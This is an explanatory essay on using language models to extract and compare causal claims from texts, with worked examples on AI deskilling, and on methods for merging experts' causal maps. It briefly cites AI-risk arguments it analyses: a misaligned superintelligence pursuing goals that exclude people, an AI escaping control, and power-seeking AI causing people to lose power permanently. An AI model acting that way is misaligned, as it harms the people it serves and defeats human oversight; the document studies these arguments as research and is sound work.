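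Now suppose A adds: "If they get any worse, agencies will hand over even more." This link from skill to delegation closes A's loop. Powell and colleagues told their model to ignore hypothetical connections of this kind. That makes sense for evaluating social programmes, which is their field, because a wish or a guess is not evidence of what a programme did. But most of what experts believe about AI in 2050 is hypothetical, and the same instruction would leave the loop out of A's map.

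### Precision and recall

Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral of Causal Map compared a language model with human coders in *AI-assisted causal mapping* (2025). They used three sources, about 15 pages in all, of stories told by people who had received development aid. Experts had already coded the stories by hand for a 2019 evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme.

The model, a version of GPT-4, coded the stories twice. The first time it chose its own labels and revised its work in several passes. The second time it also had a partial list of the labels that the human coders had used most. People then gave each link up to two points on each of four criteria:

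- The cause and effect are the ones in the text.
- The speaker really claims that one influenced the other.
- The claim is not hypothetical.
- The arrow points from cause to effect.

According to Causal Map's summary of the study, the model found 180 links without the list, and 84 per cent of them scored eight out of eight. With the list, it found 172, and 87 per cent scored eight out of eight.

None of the criteria covers the sign of a link. The model did not record signs separately, so only the wording of a label, such as "employment" or "unemployment", could convey them. A and C disagree only about the sign of the link from "using AI" to "report writing", but that link could get full marks without showing which of them had claimed it.

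The scores measure precision, the share of extracted links that are right. Recall, the share of the links in a text that the model finds, is harder to measure because nobody can say how many links a text contains. One coder might find two links in A's sentence, another might find three by separating "stopped learning" from "cannot write", and a third might draw a single link from delegation to unnoticed mistakes. Powell and Cabral could only compare the number of links the model extracted with the number in the human coding. Similar numbers suggest that the model and the human coders worked at a similar level of detail, but they could still have found different links.

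The detailed maps differed, but they became broadly similar once the researchers merged the labels into general ones and kept only the most frequent concepts and links. Such an overview is useful for an evaluator who wants the main story. In a study of disagreement, it can remove the most interesting part, because a link that only B believes in would be among the first dropped.

The researchers describe the rating as informal. The texts were also fairly easy to extract claims from, because recipients of aid usually describe what happened to them in order. Texts by AI experts are probably harder, because an expert may qualify a claim, attribute it to an opponent or partly withdraw it later.

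### Interviews by AI and speeches by central bankers

Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan also had an AI conduct the interviews. In three rounds in late 2023, it asked online workers about the United States' problems and the reasons for them. The AI had no fixed list of questions and followed up on each answer, much as a person does in a laddering interview. At the end it summarised the conversation and asked whether the summary was accurate.

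Of the 163 interviewees, 128 finished without asking for changes and seven asked for changes or expressed dissatisfaction. The other 25 or so conversations had no summary, mostly because the person had left early. Powell and colleagues take the small number of complaints as a rough sign that the summaries were valid, but it is weak evidence because the workers had at most 19 minutes and little reason to correct a summary. An expert whose reputation depends on the map would probably read it more carefully.

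The coding was less accurate than in the later study, with 65 per cent of links scoring perfectly. Unlike in that study, the researchers estimated how many links the interviews contained, which was 1,154. The model found 1,024, or 89 per cent, but some of these were wrong. Counting only the perfect links gives about 666, or 58 per cent, which is a somewhat strict measure because a link that lost one point may still be usable. Most errors looked random, but the model made more of them on claims that human analysts also found difficult.

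The final overview map had 11 concepts and covered 42 per cent of the claims. It combined "military strengthening" and "military weakening" under "international conflict", so a reader could not tell which of the two a cause was said to produce.

The same approach can track a group's causal beliefs over time. Causal Map's *Assessing change in (cognitive models of) systems over time* applies it to 522 speeches by central bankers from 1996 to 2023, with up to 20 speeches for each year and almost 4,000 pages of text in total. The researchers use the speeches only to illustrate the method and make no claims about monetary policy. Applying the method to speeches by the heads of AI companies could show when they began to mention deskilling as an effect of AI, though a change in what they say in public may not reflect a change in what they believe.

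Cabral, Copestake and Powell (2025) tried using AI to interview doctoral students at the University of Bath and to code the interviews. *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps* (2025) builds draft maps from journal papers, partly to support exercises in which stakeholders draw their own.

### Five kinds of premise

The largest application to AI covers more than causal links. In *Why They Disagree*, revised in September 2026, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analyse the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews researchers, executives and writers for two or three hours each. They used all but two of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

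Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries they extracted conclusions and the premises that support them, and labelled each premise as one of five types. The examples in this table are about inspectors, and the last column gives the share of each type that the guests left unstated:

| Type | Example | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
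| Factual | Most agencies already use AI to write reports. | 9.1% |
| Forecast | By 2035 AI will write nearly all reports. | 4.9% |
| Causal | People forget how to do what they delegate. | 32.3% |
| Evaluative | It is bad for an agency to depend on one supplier. | 42.5% |
| Definitional | Someone who cannot work without AI is deskilled. | 39.7% |

Three symbols connect the premises. One joins premises that work only together, one shows that a premise leads to another or to the conclusion, and one attaches a value judgment to a claim. A typical chain has five premises.

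Two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Claude, carried out each task separately. An "integrator" model, GPT-4.1, then compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. This process produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about human extinction, jobs or human relationships with every pessimistic conclusion on the same topic from a different speaker. They used the models to judge whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair. The models classified 82 per cent of the pairs on extinction as incompatible, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on relationships. Someone can believe, for instance, that AI companions comfort lonely people and that companies will use these companions to manipulate people. Counting only optimists and pessimists would make these compatible views look like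 a dispute.

### One disagreement traced to its roots

When two conclusions are incompatible, the models search for divergences, which are points where the two chains contain incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and otherwise it is a root.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, concluded on the podcast that people can manage the risk of catastrophe by developing AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found three roots:

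| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | AI will keep improving and eventually modify itself. | Forecast |
| Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. | Existential risks allow no second chance. | Causal |
| Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. | Existential risks allow no second chance. | Factual |

They classed four other divergences as stemming from the first root. In one of these, LeCun thinks developers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step, while Yampolskiy thinks they would need software that stays free of bugs for a century.

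This is a helpful summary of two long conversations, but its sorting of disagreements into roots and derivatives is open to question. Even if Yampolskiy came to agree that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he could still deny that anyone can keep software free of bugs for a century. The dispute about guardrails would then remain, which would make it a root. The second and third roots rest on the same premise of Yampolskiy's and may be one disagreement. These changes would alter the statistics, which count roots by type.

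The two conclusions are also not quite opposites, because a person could think the risk is manageable and still doubt that anyone can guarantee safety forever.

### The baseline

Guests on this podcast state a lot of facts, so they might disagree about a lot of facts simply because there are more to dispute. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each premise type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the two chains.

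LeCun's chain has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has eight. Together they contain 12 factual premises, seven causal premises, three forecasts and one definition. If every premise were equally likely to be disputed, 52 per cent of the roots would be factual, 30 per cent causal and 13 per cent forecasts. Each of these types supplies one of the three roots, or 33 per cent, which puts forecasts 20 points above the baseline, causal premises 3 points above and factual premises 19 points below.

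Averaging such comparisons over all the disagreeing pairs with at least one divergence gives these results, with the baseline in brackets:

| Type of root | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
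| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causal premises are above the baseline in all three debates. The jobs debate is mainly about forecasts, such as whether new jobs will replace lost ones as they did in the past. In the relationships debate, values and definitions are also above the baseline, because guests disagree about what counts as a real connection. But there are few conclusions on that topic, and neither difference is statistically significant.

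People generally support contested claims with accepted facts. For example, one of Yampolskiy's factual premises is that perpetual motion machines are impossible, which LeCun has no reason to dispute. Facts would therefore probably fall below the baseline in debates unrelated to AI too, which makes the shortage of factual roots less informative. Comparisons between the three topics are safer because the baseline works the same way in each.

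### The causal stories on each side

The models also grouped the chains on each side by causal mechanism. This produced 143 mechanisms, which Koçak and colleagues then arranged by hand under 13 questions. The most common pessimistic mechanism on extinction, used by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that don't include people. The most common optimistic mechanism on jobs, used by 17 speakers, is that AI takes over routine tasks and people move on to more creative work or to directing the AI.

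Only one speaker in the extinction debate gives a mechanism close to A's. This speaker argues that heavy use of AI makes people dependent on it, that they gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain civilisation, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody has an incentive to learn. The catalogue records each mechanism as an ordered list of steps, so even if a speaker described A's full loop, the catalogue would show it as a one-way chain.

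The podcast contains more on A's subject than this suggests. The models classed 115 conclusions under dependency, loss of autonomy and deskilling, of which 53 were pessimistic and 39 optimistic. Another 138 were about concentrated corporate and state power, B's subject, and 101 of those were pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues did not compare pairs on either topic. Comparing pairs on these topics would be the most direct way to apply their method to the slow changes that A, B and C disagree about, provided they first separated deskilling from dependency.

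### Written arguments as Bayesian networks

Meyer's AMTAIR, which extracts models like the MTAIR map from text, also includes probabilities. It produces Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain statements connected by arrows. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every true-or-false combination of the statements that point to it. If only "delegation is high" points to "skill is low", the table for "skill is low" needs two probabilities, one for high delegation and one for low. A statement with three true-or-false causes needs eight probabilities.

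*AMTAIR* describes two stages. A language model first extracts the statements and arrows, which a person can check. The software then generates a question for each missing probability, and the model answers from the text where it can. Like the MTAIR map, the network cannot contain a loop, so the model is instructed to capture feedback but ensure that no loop remains.

Meyer tried the system on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. The resulting network has 23 statements and 29 arrows, and generated over 100 questions about probabilities. The model used Carlsmith's own estimates where they existed and, in Meyer's words, "inferred reasonable values elsewhere". Many of the numbers in the network named after Carlsmith therefore came from the model.

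The probabilities are not all consistent, either. One published excerpt gives a 20.8 per cent chance that people permanently lose power to AI, a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance if they don't. These imply a 19.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt lists 5 per cent. Meyer starts from the listed figure in a policy example where safety certification cuts the risk from about 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

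Human readers have trouble with the probabilities too. Two people experienced in argument analysis independently extracted networks from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the risks of near-term AI. They agreed almost perfectly on the main statements and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Readers can reasonably turn the "may" in the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" into very different numbers. Each person took four to six hours, while the software took under two minutes. These results favour using a model to draft the structure and asking the author for the probabilities.

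### Premises and theories that the model supplies

In Koçak and colleagues' data, 76 per cent of the conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The language models fill in a premise that would make the argument coherent, but often several different premises would do so. Suppose A thinks that people forget how to do what they delegate, while B thinks that suppliers make themselves hard to replace. Either could say, "Agencies use more AI every year, so by 2035 they won't manage without it." If B says it and the model fills in A's premise, the causal map will show A and B agreeing about the cause when they disagree.

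The comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio shows how much can depend on such premises. Altman thinks AI will destroy some jobs, create others and make society richer. Dalio thinks automation helps on average but creates dangerous inequality that calls for an emergency plan. The models found four roots:

| Question | Type | Dalio's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Will the gains be widely shared? | Causal | Stated |
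| Will lost jobs be replaced without new policy? | Causal | Supplied |
| Is the change desirable overall? | Evaluative | Supplied |
| Does it call for urgent action? | Evaluative | Supplied |

The supplied premises are plausible, since someone who wants an emergency plan presumably thinks the problem won't solve itself. The one root that uses Dalio's own words is less convincing. Altman's premise is that society and individuals will become much richer, and Dalio's is that automation widens gaps in wealth. Both could be true if everyone gains and the rich gain most. The models labeled the premises incompatible because they interpreted Altman's as implying that the gains would be widely shared.

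Koçak and colleagues discuss a related objection, that speakers leave their values unstated and a text analysis might count this silence as agreement. They reply that their method recovers unstated values, and that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to causal beliefs and forecasts, even though people had months to bring up their values.

The second reply is good evidence on extinction, but that project did not study jobs or relationships. The first reply is weaker. A model that has to fill in a speaker's values will tend to supply common ones, which would make the two sides look more alike than they are. It may also supply no values at all. Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, which is surely true, but none of the 23 premises in the two chains is a value judgment. Since every premise is marked as stated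 or supplied, researchers could repeat the analysis using only the stated ones to see whether the results hold.

Models can also add claims of their own. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about extinction are untestable. The models contrast this with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape, which they describe as a "specific, testable scenario". None of the seven premises they extracted from Yudkowsky is about testing, so the models in effect supplied his reply to Andreessen.

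Powell and colleagues warn that a language model's understanding of causation reflects a dominant view of the world, so they prefer not to let it decide which factors in a text are important. They also discarded every link whose quotation did not match the original text. This check catches invented quotations but not misread ones, such as a "because" that gives B's reason for believing something rather than its cause. Researchers could test directly whether a model favors the usual view by giving it passages in which speakers hold unusual ones, such as C's claim that delegation raises skill, and counting how often it records the usual view.

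### Agreement between models

Two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so their agreement checks consistency more than accuracy. For extinction, the two workers and the integrator all gave the same answer on whether two conclusions were incompatible in 86 per cent of pairs. Three models that each answered yes at random 82 per cent of the time would all agree in 56 per cent of pairs. The integrator also saw the workers' answers before giving its own. When the task was to identify exactly where two chains diverged, both workers agreed with the final result in only 60 per cent of cases.

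Koçak and colleagues also had two doctoral students check the extraction. The students extracted conclusions and premises from 30 summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. After the researchers revised the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same summaries without reservation and found nothing invented.

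This is reassuring about the step from summary to premises, but the students worked from summaries written by the models, so they could not notice claims that the summaries had distorted. The exercise also did not cover the later steps, which produce the results on what people disagree about. Having people independently look for the roots in a sample of 100 pairs could show whether cases like LeCun's guardrails are common.

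### A podcast is not a sample of experts

One host chooses the guests and asks the questions. Only some of the guests are experts on AI. In the relationships debate, for example, the conclusion that AI on dating platforms is worrying comes from Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist. The "seventeen speakers" are this host's guests, so their number is weak evidence of how many labour economists believe that AI will move people on to better work.

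Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes before Altman and was talking about automation in general, so comparing the two treats Dalio's older remarks as a reply to a later claim about AI.

Koçak and colleagues present the study as descriptive. They say that they analyse expressed reasoning, which may differ from the guests' private reasoning, and they call the guests "expert and expert-adjacent". They chose the podcast because its long conversations bring out more of a speaker's reasoning than short interviews do. Those are reasonable grounds for developing the method on a podcast, but to learn about experts, researchers would have to choose them first, for example with the kind of matrix used to recruit a Delphi panel, and then collect what each has written or said.

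Their statistics also treat a guest's separate conclusions as independent, although a guest who is optimistic in one is likely to reason similarly in the next, so the true margins of error are probably wider. For the causal roots in the debate on jobs, the estimated excess is 8.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 17.3, and a wider interval could include zero.

### Asking the expert to correct the map

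Most of these problems become easier if the expert is available and willing to review the map. An interviewer can read out the quotation behind each extracted link and ask whether the expert meant that link and still believes it. Dalio could say whether the three supplied premises are right, Altman could say whether "richer" meant that everyone would share the gains, and C could correct a wrong sign in seconds.

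Correcting a draft is also much quicker than starting from nothing. At half a minute per arrow, Carlsmith could review the 29 arrows in AMTAIR's network in about 15 minutes. Starting from nothing would mean asking him about every ordered pair of the network's 23 statements, which is 506 questions. Reviewing only the drafted arrows can reveal false ones but not missing ones, so the interviewer should also ask what is missing, particularly if the software has removed loops.

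The draft map may influence the expert, who might accept a plausible link without having thought about it. To test for this, the interviewer can add a few plausible links that the expert never mentioned. If the expert rejects these and accepts the extracted ones, that is good evidence that the map reflects what the expert believes. If the expert accepts nearly all the added links, the interviewer should put the draft away and ask the expert to draw the map from scratch.

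## Combining experts' causal judgments

A government that has consulted experts A, B and C still has to choose a policy, and one map would be easier to act on than three. An analyst can merge the maps in several ways, but the merged map may support conclusions that none of them would accept.

### Averaging

Analysts usually merge fuzzy cognitive maps by averaging them. In the default method, as Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How to Combine Models?*, the merged map includes every link that anyone drew, and each link gets its average strength on the maps that contain it. Panda and Kosko, in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, average over all the maps and count a missing link as zero. The two methods give these strengths:

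| Link | A | B | C | Default average | Average with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delegation → skill | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| skill → delegation | −1 | | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| skill → ability to check | 1 | | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| delegation → provider power | | 1 | | 1 | 0.33 |
| provider power → delegation | | 1 | | 1 | 0.33 |

Suppose the analyst runs both maps with the smoother function that stopped C's artificial cycle. On the default map, a temporary rise in delegation lasts and skill stays low, as A and B expect. A reader of this map could not tell that C had objected. On the map with zeros, everything slowly returns to today's level, as only C expects. With this function, a rise lasts if the products of the strengths around the two loops add up to more than about 0.44. The sum is 1.33 on the default map and 0.33 on the map with zeros.

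On both merged maps, training and limits on providers each reduce delegation, but none of the three experts expects both policies to work. The maps could still be right, since A and B may each have identified one of the two effects, but the analyst should present the combined claim as a new hypothesis and ask the experts about it.

If the analyst averages only A and C, their opposite links from delegation to skill cancel out, and the merged map seems to show no effect. Osoba and Kosko suggest preventing this by giving each concept an opposite, or "dis-concept". A's link would then run from delegation to loss of skill and C's from delegation to skill, and the merged map would keep both at half strength. This doubles the number of concepts, and skill and loss of skill may rise together when the map is run.

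An average of −0.33 is also ambiguous. It could come from three experts who all think delegation lowers skill slightly, or from A, B and C, who all think the effect is strong but disagree about its sign.

Consulting more experts does not remove the ambiguity. Osoba and Kosko point out that if the experts are roughly a random sample, the averaged map approaches the average map of the whole population of experts as the sample grows. If half of that population agrees with A and half with C, the average approaches zero.

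### Weights and other rules

Equal weights make little sense if one expert knows much more than another. The analyst can instead weight each map by its author's credibility, perhaps based on years of experience, test scores or ratings from the other experts. The weighted link from delegation to skill is C's share of the weight minus the shares of A and B, so it is positive only if C has more than half of the total. Weights can also vary by subject, with a psychologist of learning given more weight on skill and an economist more on the power of providers.

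Schuerkamp and colleagues sorted nine published methods of merging fuzzy cognitive maps into three kinds. Frequentist methods rely on how often concepts and links occur across the maps. Set-theoretic methods use operations such as keeping every link that appears on any map, as the default method does. In participatory methods, researchers go back to the experts for more information. Only two of the nine methods select which concepts or links to keep, and none came with criteria for judging whether a merged map is good.

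To fill this gap, Schuerkamp and colleagues propose nine criteria and use them to compare three rules: keep every link, keep the links on more than half of the maps, or keep only the links on all of them. Only the first rule is certain to preserve feedback when every expert's map has a loop. The maps of A, B and C each have a loop. As in the workshop voting example, the majority rule produces A's map and loses B's loop. The unanimity rule leaves no links, because the experts disagree about the sign of the only link all three drew.

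### Voting on links

Voting can also create a loop. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine an aid agency that asks three experts about the causes of famine. Write X for crop yields, Y for famine and Z for political conflict:

| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Y → Z | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Z → X | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

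Each expert's chain has no loop, but the majority accepts all three links, which together form a loop. More generally, majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent, a problem that List and Pettit (2004) discuss in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

Bradley and colleagues prove that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. If there are three or more variables, no rule for merging judgments about which variables directly cause which can meet all four of these conditions:

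- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every possible combination of loop-free maps.
- **Acyclicity.** The merged map never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness.** Whether the merged map includes a link depends only on the experts' judgments about that link, and the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no expert whose map always becomes the merged map.

The proof that they conflict uses winning groups. A group of experts is a winning group for a link if the rule accepts the link when exactly those experts do. When the experts divide over a link, unbiasedness makes exactly one side a winning group. Any three winning groups, one for each link in a possible loop, must have a member in common. Otherwise, if exactly those groups accepted their links, no expert would accept all three. Every expert's map could then be free of loops, yet the rule would accept the whole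 loop.

This implies that the same groups win on every link, and that the overlap of two winning groups also wins. (If it did not, everyone outside the overlap would form a winning group, and those three groups would have no member in common, which is impossible.) So any winning group of two or more contains a smaller one. When all the experts are divided into one member of the group and everybody else, one side must win. If the member wins alone, that person is the smaller group. If everybody else wins, the smaller group is their overlap with the original group. Repeating this step leaves a single expert who wins on every link and is therefore a dictator.

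### Which condition to give up

Acyclicity seems the easiest condition to drop here, because causal maps may contain loops and those of A, B and C all do. Bradley and colleagues are reluctant to drop it, since most theorists of causation take causal relations to be loop-free. Both views can be right if the loops describe processes over time. But even if loops are allowed, the three famine experts' votes create one that none of them believes in. An analyst who merges maps by voting should therefore look for loops that appear on no individual map and ask the experts about them.

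Another way to prevent loops is to relax universal domain by putting dates on the concepts. If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and causes always come before effects, voting cannot produce a loop. The majority's map is also free of loops if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every link, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of experts, the majority's map is then the same as the middle expert's.

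The analyst could drop either of the two parts of unbiasedness. One option is to make a link harder to accept than to reject. With m concepts and n experts, a voting rule is certain to avoid loops only if it requires more than n(m − 1)/m votes to accept a link. For 20 experts, this means at least 16 votes with four concepts and all 20 with 20 concepts. A threshold this high may leave very few links.

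The other option is to let the decision on one link depend on the others. The analyst can take the votes on the links one at a time, skipping any link that would complete a loop. In the famine example, starting with X → Y and then Y → Z rules out Z → X and gives expert 1's map. Other orders give expert 2's or expert 3's map, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the loop-free map that has the fewest total disagreements with the experts' maps. In this example, the three experts' own maps tie with four disagreements each.

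Voting link by link can also hide agreement. Suppose three experts all think that delegation makes people worse at checking AI's work, but one attributes this to lost skill, one to reduced attention and one to lack of time. No link gets more than one vote, so the map produced by majority vote shows no effect. Bradley and colleagues raise this kind of case without offering a solution. An analyst can at least ask each expert about the overall effect and report the answers separately from the map.

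The last option is to let one trusted expert, a "dictator", draw the causal map while everyone contributes probabilities. Bradley and colleagues think this may sometimes be reasonable.

Averaging the experts' probabilities without using their maps is simpler, but it can also lose something the experts agree on. Suppose two experts consider drought and political instability unrelated. One gives each a 10 per cent chance, and the other gives each 50 per cent. The averages are 30 per cent each, so if the two are unrelated, the chance of both should be 9 per cent. But the experts' own figures for both are 1 and 25 per cent, which average 13 per cent. The averaged probabilities therefore imply a connection between drought and instability that both experts deny. Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the map first, then averaging the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An expert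 who rejects part of the map may find it hard to estimate these probabilities, because they involve causal links the expert doesn't believe in.

### Merging compatible models

*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) merges experts' models only where they are compatible. It uses structural causal models, which have equations in place of simple arrows. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and an equation determines each of the others from its causes. To represent a policy, the analyst replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. The models may not contain loops.

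For a small example, leave out the link from skill back to delegation in the maps of A and C, and let every variable be 0 (low) or 1 (high). Add the fourth expert from the comparison of maps, who links delegation directly to the ability to check:

| Model | Equation for skill | Equation for ability to check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − delegation | skill |
| Fourth expert | | 1 − delegation |
| C | delegation | skill |

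Two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one of them gives the same account as the other in equal or greater detail. A's model and the fourth expert's share two variables, delegation and the ability to check. Delegation is the direct cause of the ability to check in the fourth expert's model, and it is the first shared variable reached when tracing back from the ability to check in A's model. Both models also predict the same ability to check at each level of delegation, so they are compatible, and the merged model uses A's more detailed equations. The fourth expert's conclusion still holds in the merged model, which a policymaker can also use to examine what training would do.

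C's model is incompatible with those of A and the fourth expert because it predicts a high ability to check when delegation is high, while theirs predict a low one. When whole models conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues suggest dividing them into parts and merging the parts that agree. For example, two models of radicalisation in American prisons disagreed about the causes of disorder but had compatible accounts of how prisons become open to outside radical groups.

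Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their approach meets every condition of the theorem except equal treatment of "yes" and "no", which they consider an unreasonable requirement. Their claim to meet universal domain is generous, because the merging operation is undefined for incompatible models. They avoid the theorem mainly by not merging the models of experts who truly disagree.

They handle the remaining disagreements with weights. The policymaker states a degree of confidence in each expert, and the method calculates the probability that exactly a given set of experts is right. In their version of the famine example, the policymaker has confidence of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in experts 1, 2 and 3. Only the models of experts 2 and 3 are compatible:

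| Experts who are right | Calculation | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.08 | 14% |
| 2 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 32% |
| 3 only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 32% |

Only expert 3 thinks that government corruption contributes to famine, by causing political conflict. The last two rows both use expert 3's model, so the probability that corruption contributes to famine is 0.30/0.56, or about 54 per cent. This assumes that at least one expert is right.

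It also assumes that the experts are right or wrong independently of one another. Suppose two experts hold rival models and the policymaker has confidence of 0.5 in each expert, so each model gets half the weight. If a colleague of the first expert submits an identical model, and the policymaker has the same confidence in the colleague, that model's weight rises to 75 per cent. This increase would be a mistake if the two were merely repeating what they learned from the same teacher.

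### Missing links and missing concepts

Expert A says that skill affects delegation and expert B says that provider power does, but they may not have considered each other's causes. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) therefore record which possible causes each expert considered for each variable, including those the expert rejected.

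In the paper's main example, two scientists study a chemical reaction. The second thinks it occurs when the amounts of two reactants add up to at least 5. The first also considers temperature, and puts the threshold at 9 in freezing conditions, 5 in cool conditions and 4 in hot conditions. The first scientist can explain the second's results by supposing that the second worked in cool conditions, so the merged model uses the first scientist's equation for the reaction. Only the second scientist considered temperature when modelling the production of one reactant, so the merged model uses the second scientist's equation for that.

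This method would not yet merge A's and B's models. An expert can explain another's view of a variable only after considering every cause that the other considered. A has not considered provider power as a cause of delegation, and B has not considered skill, so an interviewer would have to ask at least one of them about the missing cause. If A accepted that powerful providers increase delegation, A's revised equation might explain B's observations, and the merged model could combine it with B's account of how providers gain power. Before merging, the analyst would have to assign each concept a date, because these models cannot contain loops either.

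Friedenberg and Halpern show that merging two experts' causal models can create a loop even when neither model has one. If one expert's links run from P to Q and from R to S, and the other's run from Q to R and from S to P, the four links form a loop. They also warn against explanations that require a different hidden circumstance for every observation, and suggest that policymakers could limit the number of hidden circumstances allowed.

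Panda and Kosko try to estimate a concept that an expert left out. They add a blank concept to the expert's map, then adjust its links until the map reproduces the system's known behaviour. They tested this on a five-concept map of dolphins threatened by sharks, which settles into a repeating cycle. Three invented experts each left out a different concept. In the map without the threat, for example, the dolphins rested forever. The average of the three adjusted maps came close to reproducing the original cycle.

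However, the estimated links were often wrong. In the original map, running away reduces clustering in a herd with a strength of −1, but the estimate for the expert who had omitted clustering was +0.83. A map with wrong links can therefore reproduce the system's behaviour and still lead to the wrong policy. The method also requires knowledge of how the system behaves, and nobody has yet observed a society go through decades of delegation to AI. Interviews with people outside the panel are more promising. The building inspector, for example, pointed out that extra site visits leave less time for checking.

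### Belief and plausibility

Sometimes many experts have no opinion on a causal link. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains a way to keep ignorance separate from doubt. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you have not seen.

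Lohn applies these measures to AI catastrophes, but an analyst could also use them for a causal link. Suppose ten equally credible experts consider whether loss of skill increases delegation. Three say yes, one says no and six have no opinion. As a simple tally, belief is 0.3 and plausibility is 0.9. Counting only the four with an opinion would give 75 per cent agreement, which hides that most of the panel had no opinion.

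For experts who are partly certain, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the claim is true, certainty that it is false, and ignorance. On the claim that delegation lowers skill, suppose A gives [0.8, 0, 0.2] and C gives [0, 0.6, 0.4]. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each of A's numbers by each of C's:

- True: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- False: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Neither expert knows: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
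- Conflict: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, so belief is 0.32 and plausibility is 0.88. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the rest by 0.52, so belief is 0.62 and plausibility is 0.77. Yager's rule seems more suitable here, because a sharp disagreement between A and C should reduce certainty. Under either rule, an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] does not change the result, whereas a zero in an average would pull the link towards "no effect".

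Both rules require the experts' evidence to be independent. In Lohn's example, two experts have no evidence against a claim and certainties of 0.15 and 0.20 in its favour. Combining these gives a belief of 0.32, higher than either expert's own. If both had relied on the same colonoscopy study, this would count the study twice. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average.

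Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that experts may be worse at giving these numbers than at giving probabilities, which they have more practice giving. A high plausibility is also easy to misread. If nobody knows anything about a link, both the link and its opposite have a plausibility of 1, so a high plausibility alone cannot justify a policy.

### Keeping rival models

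Instead of merging A, B and C, the analyst can keep all three maps and test each policy on every one. The table repeats A's and B's forecasts of dependence on AI by 2050 under each policy and adds C's. Suppose that a government can also split its budget between the two policies and get half the effect of each:

| Policy | A | B | C | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10–30% | 23.3% |
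| Training | 15% | 30% | 5% | 5–30% | 16.7% |
| Limits on providers | 30% | 15% | 10% | 10–30% | 18.3% |
| Half of each | 22.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 7.5–22.5% | 17.5% |

Training has the best average, but it achieves nothing if B is right. Splitting the budget is not the best policy on any map, but its worst result is much better than the worst results of the other policies. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would split the budget, while one that trusts the average would choose training. If A and C get equal weight, training has a better average than limits on providers unless B's map gets more than 40 per cent of the total weight. To choose between them on average, the government only needs to judge whether B's weight is above or below 40 per cent.

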